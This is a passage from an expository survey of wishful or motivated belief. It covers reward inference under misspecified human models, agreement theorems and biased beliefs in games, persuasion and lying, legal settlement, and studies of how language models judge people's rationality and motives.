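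The usual remedy is causal entropy, which Ziebart introduced in 2010. Entropy measures how random something is, and a maximum-entropy method looks for the most random behaviour that still earns a given reward. The causal version counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices at each step and holds the world's probabilities fixed:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha\,H(\pi(s_t))\big)\right]$$

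Here $H$ is the entropy of the agent's choice in state $s_t$, and α sets its weight. The value of an action now includes the ordinary average over next states, so the tilt disappears. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) describes the original problem as one in which next states "conspire" to produce good outcomes. It reaches the same solution by letting the inference adjust only the agent's actions.

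Most recent methods use causal entropy, according to *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The accidental tilt is therefore mainly a risk with older methods and with exact inference in the original model, and it never arises when each action has only one possible outcome. But causal entropy removes the tilt by assuming that the person plans with the true probabilities. If Ana really is wishful, this makes the opposite error of treating her beliefs as accurate.

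### How wrong a model can be

No model of a person is perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a hopeful answer with a condition attached. Let $\theta^*$ be the numbers that define the person's true rewards, and $\tilde\theta$ the numbers that the observer infers. If the condition holds, then

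$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\, D_{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

The right side contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how the person acts, $\pi^*$, and how the model predicts a person with those rewards would act, $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the states the person visits. The number $c$ comes from the condition. As the model's predictions approach the person's real behaviour, the error in the rewards must shrink towards zero.

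For a person with false beliefs about what actions lead to, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\Delta_P$ is the greatest gap between the person's probabilities and the model's for any action. For an agent that plans far ahead, this guarantee is weak. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ at 0.99, the factor in front of $\Delta_P$ is 40,000, so even a gap of 0.01 allows a divergence of 400.

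The condition requires both the person's choices and the model's to be strongly log-concave in the rewards. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action more attractive again. Motivated belief can violate this. Suppose Ana is a pessimist, with ω = −0.5. As the shortcut becomes more valuable to her, she at first takes the long way less often. Beyond a certain point she takes it more often again, because she becomes increasingly certain that the bridge is closed. The same frequency of trips can then fit two different values of the shortcut. If β = 1, even the wishful Ana violates the formal condition when the shortcut is worth less than about 0.75 to her.

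Hong and colleagues also prove that when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, an observer can make a very large error about a person's goals even if the person's behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model's predictions. Their proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions that appear in the data, a pattern they consider unlikely in practice.

To see what happens with real behaviour, the researchers collected data from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the model from near-perfect play towards the way these people played, its estimate of the pad's location improved steadily. The observer had only one number to infer, though, and the players' mistakes had no obvious connection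 with what they wanted.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which mistakes the standard models tolerate. If the observer only needs to know which course of action is best for the person, the softmax model works for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. The wishful Ana doesn't meet this condition if she values the shortcut at between 0.90 and 2.33, because she prefers it even though the long way is better for her. An observer that assumes objective belief will then conclude that the shortcut is best. Outside that range, the observer identifies the best route correctly but still overestimates how much she values the shortcut. If the observer needs to rank all courses of action correctly, the softmax model can be wrong only about the value of β.

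They also found that none of the standard models is guaranteed to identify the best course of action if the observer has the transition probabilities wrong. They expected small errors to do little harm but left the question open. Two years later, Skalse and Abate (2024) returned to it in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both functions rank all courses of action identically. Even if the error in the transition probabilities is arbitrarily small, the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate consider very large.

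As an extreme example, suppose an open bridge is worth 7,000 to Ana and a closed one −3,000. If the bridge has a 30% chance of being open, the shortcut is worth 0. If the chance is 30.1%, the shortcut is worth 10. An observer that considers such rewards possible can't rely on a probability that is even slightly wrong. But an observer that knows a closed bridge delays Ana by ten minutes can rule them out. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards may avoid the problem, as long as the true reward is still included.

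Skalse and Abate also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error. Two sets of rewards can be numerically close yet lead to opposite actions, if both are tiny and one is the negative of the other. They add that nobody has established how often log-concavity holds. The two sets of results are still compatible, because Hong and colleagues bound the average error for well-behaved choices, while Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every possible reward function. Their longer paper from the same year, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cites the simulations by Chan and colleagues as evidence that wrong models cause large errors and that better models reduce them.

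The most useful of these results for motivated belief is the 2024 paper's general condition that the softmax model keeps the error small if and only if the person acts as the model would predict for someone with slightly different rewards. The wishful Ana who values the shortcut at 1.82 acts like an objective Ana who values it at 5, which is a large difference. If ω were 0.05 instead of 0.5, she would act like an objective Ana who values it at 2.1, and the observer's mistake would hardly matter.

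### Inferring rewards and beliefs together

An observer can try to infer a person's beliefs instead of assuming they are correct. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, do this in two stages. They first watch someone perform tasks with known rewards and find the beliefs about what each action does that best explain the person's choices. They then use these beliefs to infer what the person wants in new tasks. In a game, their software infers what a player thinks the controls will do, then makes the game respond that way.

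This works well for a stable misunderstanding, such as underestimating gravity. Motivated belief is harder because it changes with the reward. Suppose the colleague knows that the shortcut is worth 1 to Ana one week, and infers from how often she takes it that she thinks the bridge has a 54% chance of being open. The next week, a new café on the far side raises the shortcut's value to 3. If ω is 0.5, her belief rises to 76%. If the colleague assumes it is still 54%, he will infer a value of 4.7. That is too high, though much closer than the 9.1 he would infer if he assumed she believed the true 30%. To get the right answer, he would have to use the first week to estimate ω rather than a fixed probability.

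*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) infers the beliefs of an agent that forages for rewards and cannot see the whole state of the world. The method closely recovered the agent's internal model. Wu and colleagues say it can also detect false beliefs about how parts of a task are connected, if the observer includes those connections among the possibilities. In principle, an observer could include a link between how good an outcome is and how likely the agent thinks it is.

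When the observer knows neither the rewards nor the beliefs, it faces the ambiguity of the bridge again. Wei and colleagues estimate both at once, by choosing the reward function $R$ and the believed transition probabilities $\hat P$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \hat\pi(a \mid s; R, \hat P) + \lambda \ln \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\big]$$

The first term is larger when the reward and the beliefs together make the person's actions probable. The second is larger when the beliefs match what happened after each action. The number λ represents how accurate the observer thinks the person's beliefs are. As Wei and colleagues point out, without the second term the observer can explain an action equally well by a high reward or by a falsely optimistic belief about its outcome.

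They demonstrated this with a simulated traveller crossing a grid of 25 squares from one corner to the opposite one. The grid allows no diagonal moves, and the traveller had no optimistic bias. With λ at only 0.001, their method nevertheless attributed wishful thinking to the traveller, inferring that it believed in diagonal moves, most of which led towards the goal. The method also spread the reward too widely, giving the goal a weight of 0.21 instead of the true value of 1. With λ at 0.5, the weight rose to 0.43 and the method inferred fewer diagonal moves.

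A high λ would not solve the problem for Ana. It pushes the inferred beliefs towards the truth even if the person's own beliefs are false. At the limit, it becomes the econometricians' assumption of rational expectations, under which wishful thinking looks like extra desire. Wei and colleagues chose this design mainly to train machines that perform well in situations the data does not cover, and they leave the question of which assumptions suit biased people to future work.

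### What each mistake costs

The harm from a wrong inference depends on what the observer does with it. Suppose a driverless car takes Ana to work and has learned from her habit of taking the shortcut. She may be wishful and value it at 1, or objective and value it at 3. The car can copy her choice, overrule it, or find out whether the bridge is open before setting off. The table shows what she can expect to gain on average:

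| What the car does | Wishful Ana, shortcut worth 1 | Objective Ana, shortcut worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Goes the long way | 0 | 0 |
| Checks the bridge, then chooses | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If Ana is wishful and the car takes the shortcut, she loses 0.4 compared with the long way. This is the loss from under-attribution, or missing her wishful thinking. If Ana is objective and the car overrules her, she loses 0.2 from over-attribution. Since the first loss is twice the second, the car should overrule her if the probability that she is wishful is above one third.

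The wishful Ana is still better off going the long way even if her pleasure in expecting an open bridge counts as part of her welfare, as Brunnermeier and Parker would count it. With ω at 0.5, she expects the shortcut to be worth 0.08. If anticipation and outcome count equally, taking it is worth −0.16 to her.

With other values, over-attribution can be the more serious mistake. The wishful Ana's loss is at most 0.43, because she doesn't take the shortcut unless it is worth at least 0.90 to her, and once it is worth more than 2.33 her choice is right. The objective Ana's loss has no such limit. If the shortcut is worth 10 to her, she loses 2.3 every morning by being overruled.

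The balance changes again if Ana loses 10 instead of 1 when the bridge is closed. Without wishful thinking, she would take the shortcut only if it was worth more than 23. With ω still at 0.5, she takes it whenever it is worth more than about 0.15, because a worse outcome gives her a stronger motive to believe that it won't happen. She could then lose almost 7 per trip in a car that copies her. Checking for wishful thinking is therefore most important when a person has little to gain and a lot to lose.

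Telling the wishful Ana that the bridge has a 30% chance of being open would not change her mind, because she already has that evidence. Checking the bridge is worthwhile whichever Ana is in the car, as long as the check itself lowers the payoff by less than 0.3.

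## Games in which a player's beliefs may follow its wishes

A bridge is open or closed whatever Ana thinks. A rival or a business partner may behave differently because of what she thinks, and may have evidence she lacks. If that person is very confident, she has to decide whether the confidence comes from evidence or hope.

Game theorists usually rule out disagreements caused by players' wishes by making the common-prior assumption. Under this assumption, all players start with the same probabilities and disagree only because they have seen different things. The economist John Harsanyi defended it by arguing that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different beliefs. If the assumption holds, a rival's unusual confidence always reflects private evidence.

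### Why objective people cannot agree to disagree

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people share a prior and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

In Aumann's illustration, two people, here called Ana and Tom, each privately toss the same coin once. At first, they treat every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. Ana gets tails and puts the chance that the next toss lands heads at 1/3. Tom gets heads and puts it at 2/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other tossed, and both move to 1/2.

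The proof is short. Group together the states of the world that Ana cannot tell apart, and call each group a cell. The smallest event $C$ that is common knowledge consists of whole cells, $C_1, C_2$ and so on. If it is common knowledge that her probability for event $A$ is $q_1$, it must be $q_1$ in every one of those cells, so

$$P(A \mid C) = \sum_j P(A \mid C_j)\,P(C_j \mid C) = q_1$$

The same argument with Tom's cells gives $P(A \mid C) = q_2$, so $q_1 = q_2$.

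Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, which we can picture as cards numbered 1 to 4. Ana and Tom each assign a probability to the card on the table being either 1 or 4. Ana learns whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), Tom learns only whether it is 4, and each knows what kind of information the other gets. If the card is 1, Ana's probability is 1/2 and Tom's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's number. But Tom doesn't know that Ana knows his number, because he can't rule out that the card is 3, in which case she wouldn't know it.

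Ana and Tom stop disagreeing once they tell each other their probabilities. When Tom announces 1/3, both know that the card is not 4. If Ana had learned that the card was high, she would now be certain that it was 3, and her probability would fall to zero. When she repeats 1/2, Tom realises that the card is 1 or 2 and moves to 1/2 as well.

Aumann's agreement theorem depends on more than a shared prior. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (Lederman, 2015) identifies four assumptions that the proof uses but Aumann's statement of the theorem omits. One is that it is common knowledge between the two people that each revises the prior by Bayes' rule, which fails if either is a wishful thinker. Aumann remarked that people who respect each other's opinions often do disagree, and that this might count against common priors. But he thought the disagreement might also come from systematic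 errors, and he passed on a suggestion by the psychologist Amos Tversky that people may disregard information they find unpleasant.

### What a wishful rival's confidence reveals

Return to the coin, and suppose that Tom wins a prize if the next toss lands heads. If he is wishful, his desire multiplies the odds he gives to heads by four. After tossing tails, his odds should be 1 to 2, but he makes them 2 to 1 and says 2/3. An objective Tom would say the same after tossing heads. Ana, who has tossed tails herself, can take his answer in three ways:

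| Ana's view of Tom | What his answer of 2/3 tells her | Her new probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| He is objective | He tossed heads | 1/2 |
| He is wishful | He tossed tails | 1/4 |
| Either is equally likely | Nothing | 1/3, as before |

If Ana knew that Tom was wishful, and by how much, she would learn as much from him as she would if he were objective. She learns less only because she is unsure whether he is wishful or objective.

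Now suppose Ana knows that Tom is wishful and tells him about her own toss. Both then know about the same two tails. Her probability is 1/4. His odds should be 1 to 3, but his desire makes them 4 to 3, or 57%. They can keep telling each other these numbers without getting any closer. This does not contradict the theorem, because applying Bayes' rule to Ana's prior would not give Tom's answer.

Disagreement that remains after people have pooled their evidence is therefore a reason to suspect wishful thinking, but not proof of it, because Tom might have started with a different prior for reasons unrelated to the prize. People with identical interests can also come to disagree. Banerjee, Davis and Gondhi (2022), in *Motivated Beliefs in Coordination Games*, describe conditions under which wishful players who start out alike come to interpret the same public information differently. In their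 model, better public information can widen the disagreement.

### Wishful thinking about other people's moves

Tom's wish concerned a coin, but in many games a player is uncertain about what the other player will do. *Wishful Thinking in Strategic Environments* (Yildiz, 2007) defines a wishful thinker as a player who expects the highest payoff possible given what she knows about the others' moves. This is the limit of the exponential tilt as the coupling strength goes to infinity.

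His main example is a standard coordination game. Ana and Tom want to have lunch together but cannot contact each other. If they meet at the bakery, the meal is worth 2 to her and 1 to him. If they meet at the canteen, it is worth 1 to her and 2 to him. Eating alone is worth nothing to either. If Ana is wishful, then unless she knows that Tom won't be at the bakery, she is certain that he will be and goes there herself. So she never goes to the canteen while Tom goes to the bakery, but she may go to the bakery while a wishful Tom goes to the canteen, each certain that the other is coming.

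Knowing about each other's bias doesn't help them. Ana may know that Tom is wishful and still expect him at the bakery, because even a wishful Tom would go there if he knew that she was going. She only has to persuade herself that he knows. Yildiz shows that this missed lunch can happen even if it is common knowledge that both are wishful.

He finds the possible outcomes by crossing out every combination of moves that a wishful player could not have been part of, then repeating the test on those that remain. Each round adds a layer of knowledge, first that both players are wishful, then that both know this, and so on. In almost all two-player games, the moves that remain after every round are those in some pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, a combination of definite moves in which each player's move is the best reply to the other's. In the missed lunch, the two players choose moves from different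 equilibria.

An observer who sees Ana make an equilibrium move therefore can't conclude that she predicted Tom's move correctly. If the game has no such equilibrium, as when one person wants to meet and the other wants to avoid meeting, the elimination usually leaves nothing. In those games, it cannot be common knowledge that both players are wishful.

Yildiz suspects that people are more wishful about one another's strategies than about physical facts, because other people are harder to predict. If that is right, motivated belief should be more likely to appear in games than in a task with a board and a falling marble.

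### When a false belief pays

Heller and Winter (2020) explain in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* why experience might not correct such mistakes. A false belief can change how other people behave in ways that benefit the person who holds it.

In one model, each player has a rule that turns the opponent's real strategy into a perceived one. Players choose the best reply to what they perceive. The rules are in equilibrium if neither player would do better with a different rule, given how the opponent would respond.

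Suppose two bakers set prices and baking costs nothing. With sales and earnings measured in hundreds, each baker sells 4 loaves, minus their own price, plus their competitor's price. The best price is half the sum of 4 and the competitor's price, so two objective bakers both charge 4 and earn 16. Now suppose one of them, Maya, is convinced that her competitor will charge 8, which would suit her well, so she charges 6. If he anticipates this, his best reply is to charge 5, and she earns 18 instead of 16.

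Now let the bakers choose quantities instead. They sell at the same market, where the price is 12 minus the total number of loaves. Objective bakers bring 4 each and again earn 16. If Maya is convinced that her competitor will bring nothing, she brings 6. He cuts back to 3, and she again earns 18. The table gives Maya's profit and then her competitor's:

| | Choosing prices | Choosing quantities |
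|---|---|---|
| Both are objective | 16 and 16 | 16 and 16 |
| Maya is wishful and he responds to it | 18 and 25 | 18 and 9 |
| Maya is wishful and he acts as if she were not | 12 and 24 | 12 and 8 |
| Both are wishful in the same way | 24 and 24 | 0 and 0 |

Maya's false belief helps her only if her competitor expects her to charge 6 and responds to that. He doesn't need to know why she will charge 6, or that she is mistaken. She also has to be stuck with the belief. If he thought she would correct it by the morning, he would have no reason to change his own price.

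Heller and Winter suggest that a person's belief can become both fixed and visible when, for example, they read only a partisan newspaper, follow an ideology passionately, or have a naive or narcissistic personality. They interpret biases as the result of social learning, but do not model how people acquire them. Whether such a belief is motivated depends on its origin. If Maya copied her confidence from a successful baker and would keep it whatever she wanted, her belief is false but not motivated.

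Heller and Winter show that every game has an equilibrium like the one in the second row of the table, in which one player has a fixed belief and the other is objective and responds to what she really does. They also prove that wishful thinking is stable when players' choices reinforce each other, as with prices, where each baker wants to charge more if the other does, and when each player's choice discourages the other's, as with quantities. Pessimism is stable in a rarer class of games, for instance when one firm sets a price and the other a quantity. If one player has a move that is best whatever the other does, biased beliefs make no difference to the outcome.

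These results weaken the argument that experts should be treated as objective because they have had time to learn from their mistakes. If a negotiator's overconfidence has won her concessions, thirty years of experience will have strengthened it.

### Persuading someone who wants to believe

Maya's competitor has to take her beliefs as given. In Augias and Barreto's model, a sender tries to change a wishful listener's beliefs by controlling what evidence he receives. The sender chooses a policy in advance, such as which test results will trigger a public warning, and cannot break it afterwards. She knows how wishful the listener is. He understands the policy, so he gives little weight to a warning that she issues too readily.

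The listener's belief is the exponential tilt from Caplin and Leahy's trade-off between a pleasant expectation and the cost of distortion. If we put the tilted belief back into that trade-off, the best balance he can reach with action $a$ is

$$\frac{1}{\omega} \ln \sum_s p(s)\, e^{\omega u(a,s)}$$

where $p$ is what an objective person would believe after the same evidence. He takes the action for which this is largest. Unlike Ana at the bridge, who simply compared how good her options looked, he counts the cost of deceiving himself against an option.

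Augias and Barreto apply this to a health agency that wants people to take a preventive treatment. In one of their numerical examples, the risk of infection is either 10% or 90%, falling ill lowers a person's payoff by 2, the treatment lowers it by 0.5 and prevents 80% of infections, and ω is 2. An objective person takes the treatment once the evidence puts the chance that the risk is high at 27%, while a wishful person doesn't take it until that chance reaches 69%.

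If the public initially gives the high risk a probability of 20%, the agency's best policy is to warn whenever the risk is high, and to add false alarms when it is low until a warning is only just enough to persuade people to take the treatment. The agency can warn an objective public 75% of the time and still persuade it with every warning, but it can warn a wishful public only 29% of the time. Wishful thinking makes persuasion harder here, but it forces the agency to be more informative. Warnings to the wishful public are correct 69% of the time, compared with 27% for the objective public.

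The wishful person's belief jumps at the threshold. When the evidence supports a probability of high risk just below 69%, he declines the treatment and puts the chance at 8%. When it supports one just above 69%, he takes the treatment and puts the chance at 53%. Once he is protected, the danger matters less to him, so he has less reason to deny it. An observer who assumed that his beliefs were objective would think he had just received strong new evidence of a high risk.

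A broker can sell a risky investment more easily to a wishful client than to an objective one. Suppose the investment gains or loses 1, and keeping the money is worth 0. An objective client buys if the chance of a gain is at least 50%. With ω at 1, a wishful client buys if it is at least 27%. If the chance is actually 20%, a broker who designs her reports well can sell to the objective client 40% of the time and to the wishful one 74% of the time.

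Wishful thinking always favours an action that has both the higher best payoff and the wider gap between its good and bad outcomes. Buying is such an action in the broker's case. So is declining the treatment in the agency's case, because a person who declines and turns out to be at low risk has saved the price of the treatment. If one action has the higher best payoff and the other has the wider gap, a mildly wishful person leans towards the one with the wider gap, and a very wishful person towards the one with the higher best payoff.

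The same message can also move people's beliefs further apart. When a politician releases evidence to voters, supporters and opponents of her proposal distort it in opposite directions. Her best strategy is to persuade the median voter, and Augias and Barreto show that this strategy also makes beliefs as polarised as possible if preferences are spread evenly on both sides of that voter.

A sender who only wants to predict the listener's choice doesn't need to know that the listener is wishful. Augias and Barreto point out that a wishful listener acts exactly like an objective one whose payoffs are $e^{\omega u}$ instead of $u$. The broker only needs to learn from past sales that her client buys at 27%, but a regulator deciding whether the client needs protection must know whether he loves risk or is fooling himself.

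### Lies that suit the listener

The health agency and the broker could choose what evidence to produce but could not lie about it. A liar has more freedom, but the listener may not believe her. In an earlier paper, *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, Oey, Schachner and Vul found that people tailor their lies to what the listener believes.

In *Reasoning about knowledge in lie production*, Tan, Jara-Ettinger and Berke asked whether liars also consider what the listener might privately know. One hundred participants played an oil company that could build a pipeline only if it reported few enough bear dens. A government surveyor had inspected part of the land with them and part alone. Bears sometimes left tracks far from their dens, so a track in the shared area could expose a report of no dens. In the model, the value of a lie is the reward for getting away with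 it multiplied by the probability that the surveyor believes it. The model's predictions correlated at 0.90 with how often participants gave each report. A version that ignored what the surveyor might have seen alone reached 0.87, so most of the fit did not depend on the feature the experiment was designed to test.

Berke, Sterling and colleagues (2025), in *People use theory of mind to craft lies exploiting audience desires*, propose that people expect others to be wishful thinkers and exploit this when they lie, by telling them what they want to hear. They built this idea into a computational model, tested it in a new task, and report that it captured patterns of lying both across the group and for individual participants. The strength of the result is hard to judge because the conference abstract gives no sample size or measure of fit, and Berke lists a fuller version as under review.

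Such a strategy could work because of this bias. Tom's hope of getting the job affected his belief as good news would have, so he is already inclined to believe a recruiter who falsely tells him that things look good. If she wanted him to believe bad news, she would have to overcome the same bias.

The study is about what liars assume. Their assumptions may be wrong, as observers' assumptions about Josh seem to have been in the marble game. If so, liars will overestimate how readily others believe a flattering lie.

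### A lawsuit that should have settled

A dispute over money combines these problems. A plaintiff is suing for 100, a trial would cost each side 10, and the evidence gives the plaintiff a 50% chance of winning. He can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from a trial, so he should accept any offer above that. The defendant can expect to lose 50 + 10 = 60, so she should be willing to pay anything below that. They can settle at any figure between 40 and 60 and save the combined 20 that a trial would cost.

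Now suppose each side's log-odds shift by 0.5 in its own favour. The plaintiff puts his chance at 62.2% and demands at least 52.2. The defendant puts it at 37.8% and offers at most 47.8. No settlement satisfies both, although they have the same evidence and any figure between 40 and 60 would leave both better off than a trial. In general, they can settle only if their estimates of the plaintiff's chance differ by no more than 20 percentage points, because a trial would cost them a combined 20% of the claim. A log-odds shift of about 0.41 on each side is enough to prevent a deal.

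Under the exponential tilt, larger claims would be harder to settle. A shift of 0.5 on a claim of 100 corresponds to an ω of 0.005 per unit of money. If each side's costs stay at 10% of the claim, the parties can settle claims up to about 81 but no larger ones. Brunnermeier and Parker's model would not predict this, since multiplying all gains and losses by the same factor leaves their agent's beliefs unchanged.

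If only the plaintiff is wishful, the parties can still settle, and he benefits. The possible settlements run from 52.2 to 60. If the parties split the difference, he receives 56.1 instead of 50. As with Maya when the bakers choose quantities, the bias helps him against an objective opponent who recognises it, but both sides are worse off when the opponent has a similar bias.

Real negotiators seem to see cases differently depending on their side. Heller and Winter describe an experiment by Babcock and Loewenstein in which participants negotiated as plaintiff or defendant and predicted what the court had decided in the real case. Their predictions differed substantially by role. The experimenters assigned the roles, so the difference can't have come from people choosing the side they already believed in. Yildiz writes that Babcock and Loewenstein also report cases in which experienced negotiators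 are optimistic and know that the other side is too.

### What a machine negotiator can lose

Suppose a machine negotiates for the defendant. It correctly estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50%, knows that the plaintiff has seen the same evidence, and can make one final offer. An objective plaintiff will accept a little over 40, but a wishful one will accept nothing below 52.2.

If the machine overlooks the plaintiff's wishful thinking and offers 40, he refuses, and the defendant can expect to lose 60 at trial, which is 7.8 more than the 52.2 the plaintiff would have accepted. If it wrongly assumes the plaintiff is wishful, it offers 52.2 when he would have accepted 40, and so wastes 12.2 of the defendant's money. The machine should therefore offer 40 unless it puts the probability that the plaintiff is wishful above 61%.

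A mediator who cares about both sides would judge these mistakes differently. Offering an objective plaintiff too much only moves money from one party to the other, while offering a wishful one too little sends the case to court and costs the two of them 20. The mediator should therefore lean towards assuming wishful thinking here, although the defendant's own machine should not.

The machine's problem changes if the plaintiff may have private evidence. Suppose he says that his chance of winning is 62.2% and makes a final demand of 65. If he is objective and has a witness the machine doesn't know about, a trial will cost the defendant 72.2 on average, and the machine should pay. If he is wishful, a trial will cost 60, and it should refuse. The table shows the defendant's expected loss from each mistake:

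| The machine's decision | It misses wishful thinking | It sees wishful thinking that isn't there |
|---|---|---|
| What to offer when the evidence is shared | 7.8 | 12.2 |
| Whether to pay 65 when he may have private evidence | 5.0 | 7.2 |

Over-attributing motivated belief is the worse mistake in both cases, but its effects are opposite. The machine is too generous when the evidence is shared, because it expects the plaintiff to hold out for more, and too stubborn when he may have private evidence, because it dismisses a real witness as wishful thinking. Making the machine tougher or softer in every case therefore can't correct for the mistake.

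The machine can also ask what the plaintiff's confidence is based on. If he has a witness, he has a reason to say so, since a defendant who believed him would pay up to 72.2 instead of 60. A wishful plaintiff will point to evidence the machine has already seen. But a plaintiff who mentions nothing new may still have a good witness and prefer to surprise the other side in court.

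## Language models that judge what people believe and want

The machine that negotiated for the defendant used an explicit probability that the plaintiff was wishful, which its designers could inspect and change. A language model that reads the plaintiff's emails and advises one of the parties has no such number, because it learned during training whatever connection it makes between hoping and believing.

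### An assumption that nobody wrote down

In an explicit model, it is easy to find the assumption that desires don't affect beliefs. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) gives an example in memo, a programming language for describing how people think about one another. A box has a candy label but contains a pencil. The program gives a friend the belief that the box contains candy and makes her choose the guess she thinks is most likely to be right. Nothing in the program connects her belief to whether she likes candy. To model wishful thinking, a programmer would have to add that connection, just as Lorini had to add a constraint to a logic that otherwise treats plausibility and desirability separately.

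Asking a language model to write down beliefs and desires separately does not solve the problem. In Yang, Guo and colleagues' *ToM-agent* (2025), a language model keeps a list of what its conversation partner may believe, want and intend. It predicts the partner's next remark, compares the prediction with the real one, and revises the list. Each entry combines a belief, a desire and an intention under a single confidence score. The language model writes the whole entry, and no rule in the system controls whether it pairs strong desires with hopeful beliefs.

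Researchers could also look for beliefs and desires inside the model. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) suggests that a belief is a part of a model's state that is highly informative about what an agent has observed, while a desire is a part that is independent of those observations but highly informative about what the agent does. A wishful belief would be harder to pick out this way, because it also carries information about the agent's desires.

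Researchers mostly infer a language model's assumptions from its answers, which can change greatly with the wording of the question.

### Whether people seem rational to a language model

The clearest example is *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (2025), in which Liu, Geng and colleagues asked five language models to predict which of two gambles a person would choose, such as a sure $5 or an even chance of $10. They compared the predictions with real people's choices on 9,831 such problems, and with a simple rule that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value (average payoff).

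| Who or what chose or predicted | Correlation with the expected-value rule | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | |
| GPT-4o, answering at once | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, answering at once | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, reasoning step by step | 0.93 | 0.64 |

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it predicted that people would follow the rule almost perfectly. When it answered immediately, its predictions followed the rule less closely than people's real choices did. The best explanation Liu and colleagues found for GPT-4-Turbo's immediate answers was that it sometimes ignored the probabilities. When they asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, its predictions matched people's real choices more closely than its predictions for people did.

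Departing from expected value isn't necessarily irrational. Someone who prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 gives up $10 on average, but she may have accurate beliefs and dislike risk. The problems also stated every probability, which left little room for hope to affect belief. So although the models overestimated how closely people follow expected value, the results don't show whether the models treated people's beliefs as objective.

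In a second experiment, the models inferred preferences from choices. Each choice was of one bag of sweets from several. The models compared 47 such choices in pairs, judging which more strongly suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's and at 0.95 with a rational model's. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, GPT-4o's ranking was closer to people's (0.87) than to the rational model's (at most 0.74).

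Liu and colleagues conclude that language models share people's expectation that others will act rationally. This is consistent with the marble game, in which observers expected Josh to be wishful, because an observer can think both that people choose well given what they believe and that their hopes influence what they believe. The optimistic theory of mind makes both assumptions. A language model that has learned to judge others as people do might therefore over-attribute wishful thinking too. Choices between sweets cannot reveal whether it does, because the person choosing can see what is in each bag, so her beliefs are not in question.

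Liu and colleagues ran the preference experiment in April and May 2024, so its results describe models that are now several generations old. Other work suggests a similar tendency. *MotiveBench* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested seven families of models on 600 questions about human motives and found a tendency towards "excessive rationality and idealism". Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models experiments that economists and psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. They found that large, advanced models often answered questions about beliefs rationally, and that telling models to be rational reduced their biases. That study measured the models' own answers, though, and a model that reasons well about probabilities may still predict that people will reason badly about them.

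### Whether it notices what a speaker stands to gain

A language model often has to rely on what people tell it, and some of them have something to sell. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether models take this into account. They used a model from cognitive science in which a speaker decides what to say by weighing two rewards:

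$$R_{\text{joint}}(a) = \lambda\,R_L(a) + (1 - \lambda)\,R_S(a)$$

Here $a$ is what the listener does in response, $R_L$ is how good that is for the listener, and $R_S$ is how good it is for the speaker. The number λ measures the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for someone purely selfish to 1 for someone purely altruistic. A rational listener infers from the recommendation how good the option is likely to be.

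In one experiment, 16 speakers recommended an investment, a property or a medical treatment. They ranged from a stranger to a lover, and their reward for making the recommendation ranged from nothing to $1,000. Each language model rated how far it trusted the speaker, how strong the incentive was, and how good the option was. Wu and colleagues then compared the model's rating of the option with the rating that should follow from the other two. The correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 0.71 for o1 and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when it received the advice itself and −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received it.

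The models did much worse with real advertising. Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked three models the same kinds of question. The highest correlation was 0.19. Adding an instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the highest correlation to 0.31. The scores measure whether a model's ratings are consistent with one another, so a low score doesn't show that the model believed the advertisements.

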